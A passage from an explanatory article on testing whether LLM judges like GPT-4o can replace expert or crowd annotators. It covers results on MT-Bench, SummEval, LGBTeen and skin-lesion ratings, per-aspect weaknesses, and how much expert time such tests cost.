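| MT-Bench | Choose between two chatbot conversations | 120 | 0% | 0.77 |
| SummEval | Rate news summaries | 6,400 | 0% | 0.48 |

GPT-4o passed the test on five of the other seven datasets, which have ratings from crowdworkers or skilled annotators. It did worse against experts, even though their larger $\varepsilon$ made the test more lenient. Three expert-rated datasets are too few to show that expertise was the reason.

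Failing the test also doesn't prove that the judge is worse than an expert. GPT-4o was at least as close to the other experts as the left-out expert was just as often on MT-Bench as on LGBTeen, but MT-Bench has far fewer items, so a real advantage would be harder to prove. On SummEval, GPT-4o failed partly because of the prompt. When the researchers added four graded examples to the prompt and tested on samples of 100 summaries, GPT-4o beat 28% of the experts on average, up from none, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini beat 77%.

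A model that passes the test overall can still be weak on some qualities. LGBTeen covers ten aspects of emotional support, and all six models failed on four of them. The failures were often on aspects that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. On the skin-lesion images, which skilled annotators rated, the models did well on colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. In a specialist subject, developers should therefore run the test separately on each quality that matters.

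Testing a judge against experts takes a lot of their time. The experts who compared ELI5 answers in 2023 took 15 to 30 minutes per question. At that pace, three experts would need 75 to 150 hours in total to each compare 100 pairs of answers. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that needs only one expert. It would take 25 to 50 hours but couldn't show whether other experts would agree.
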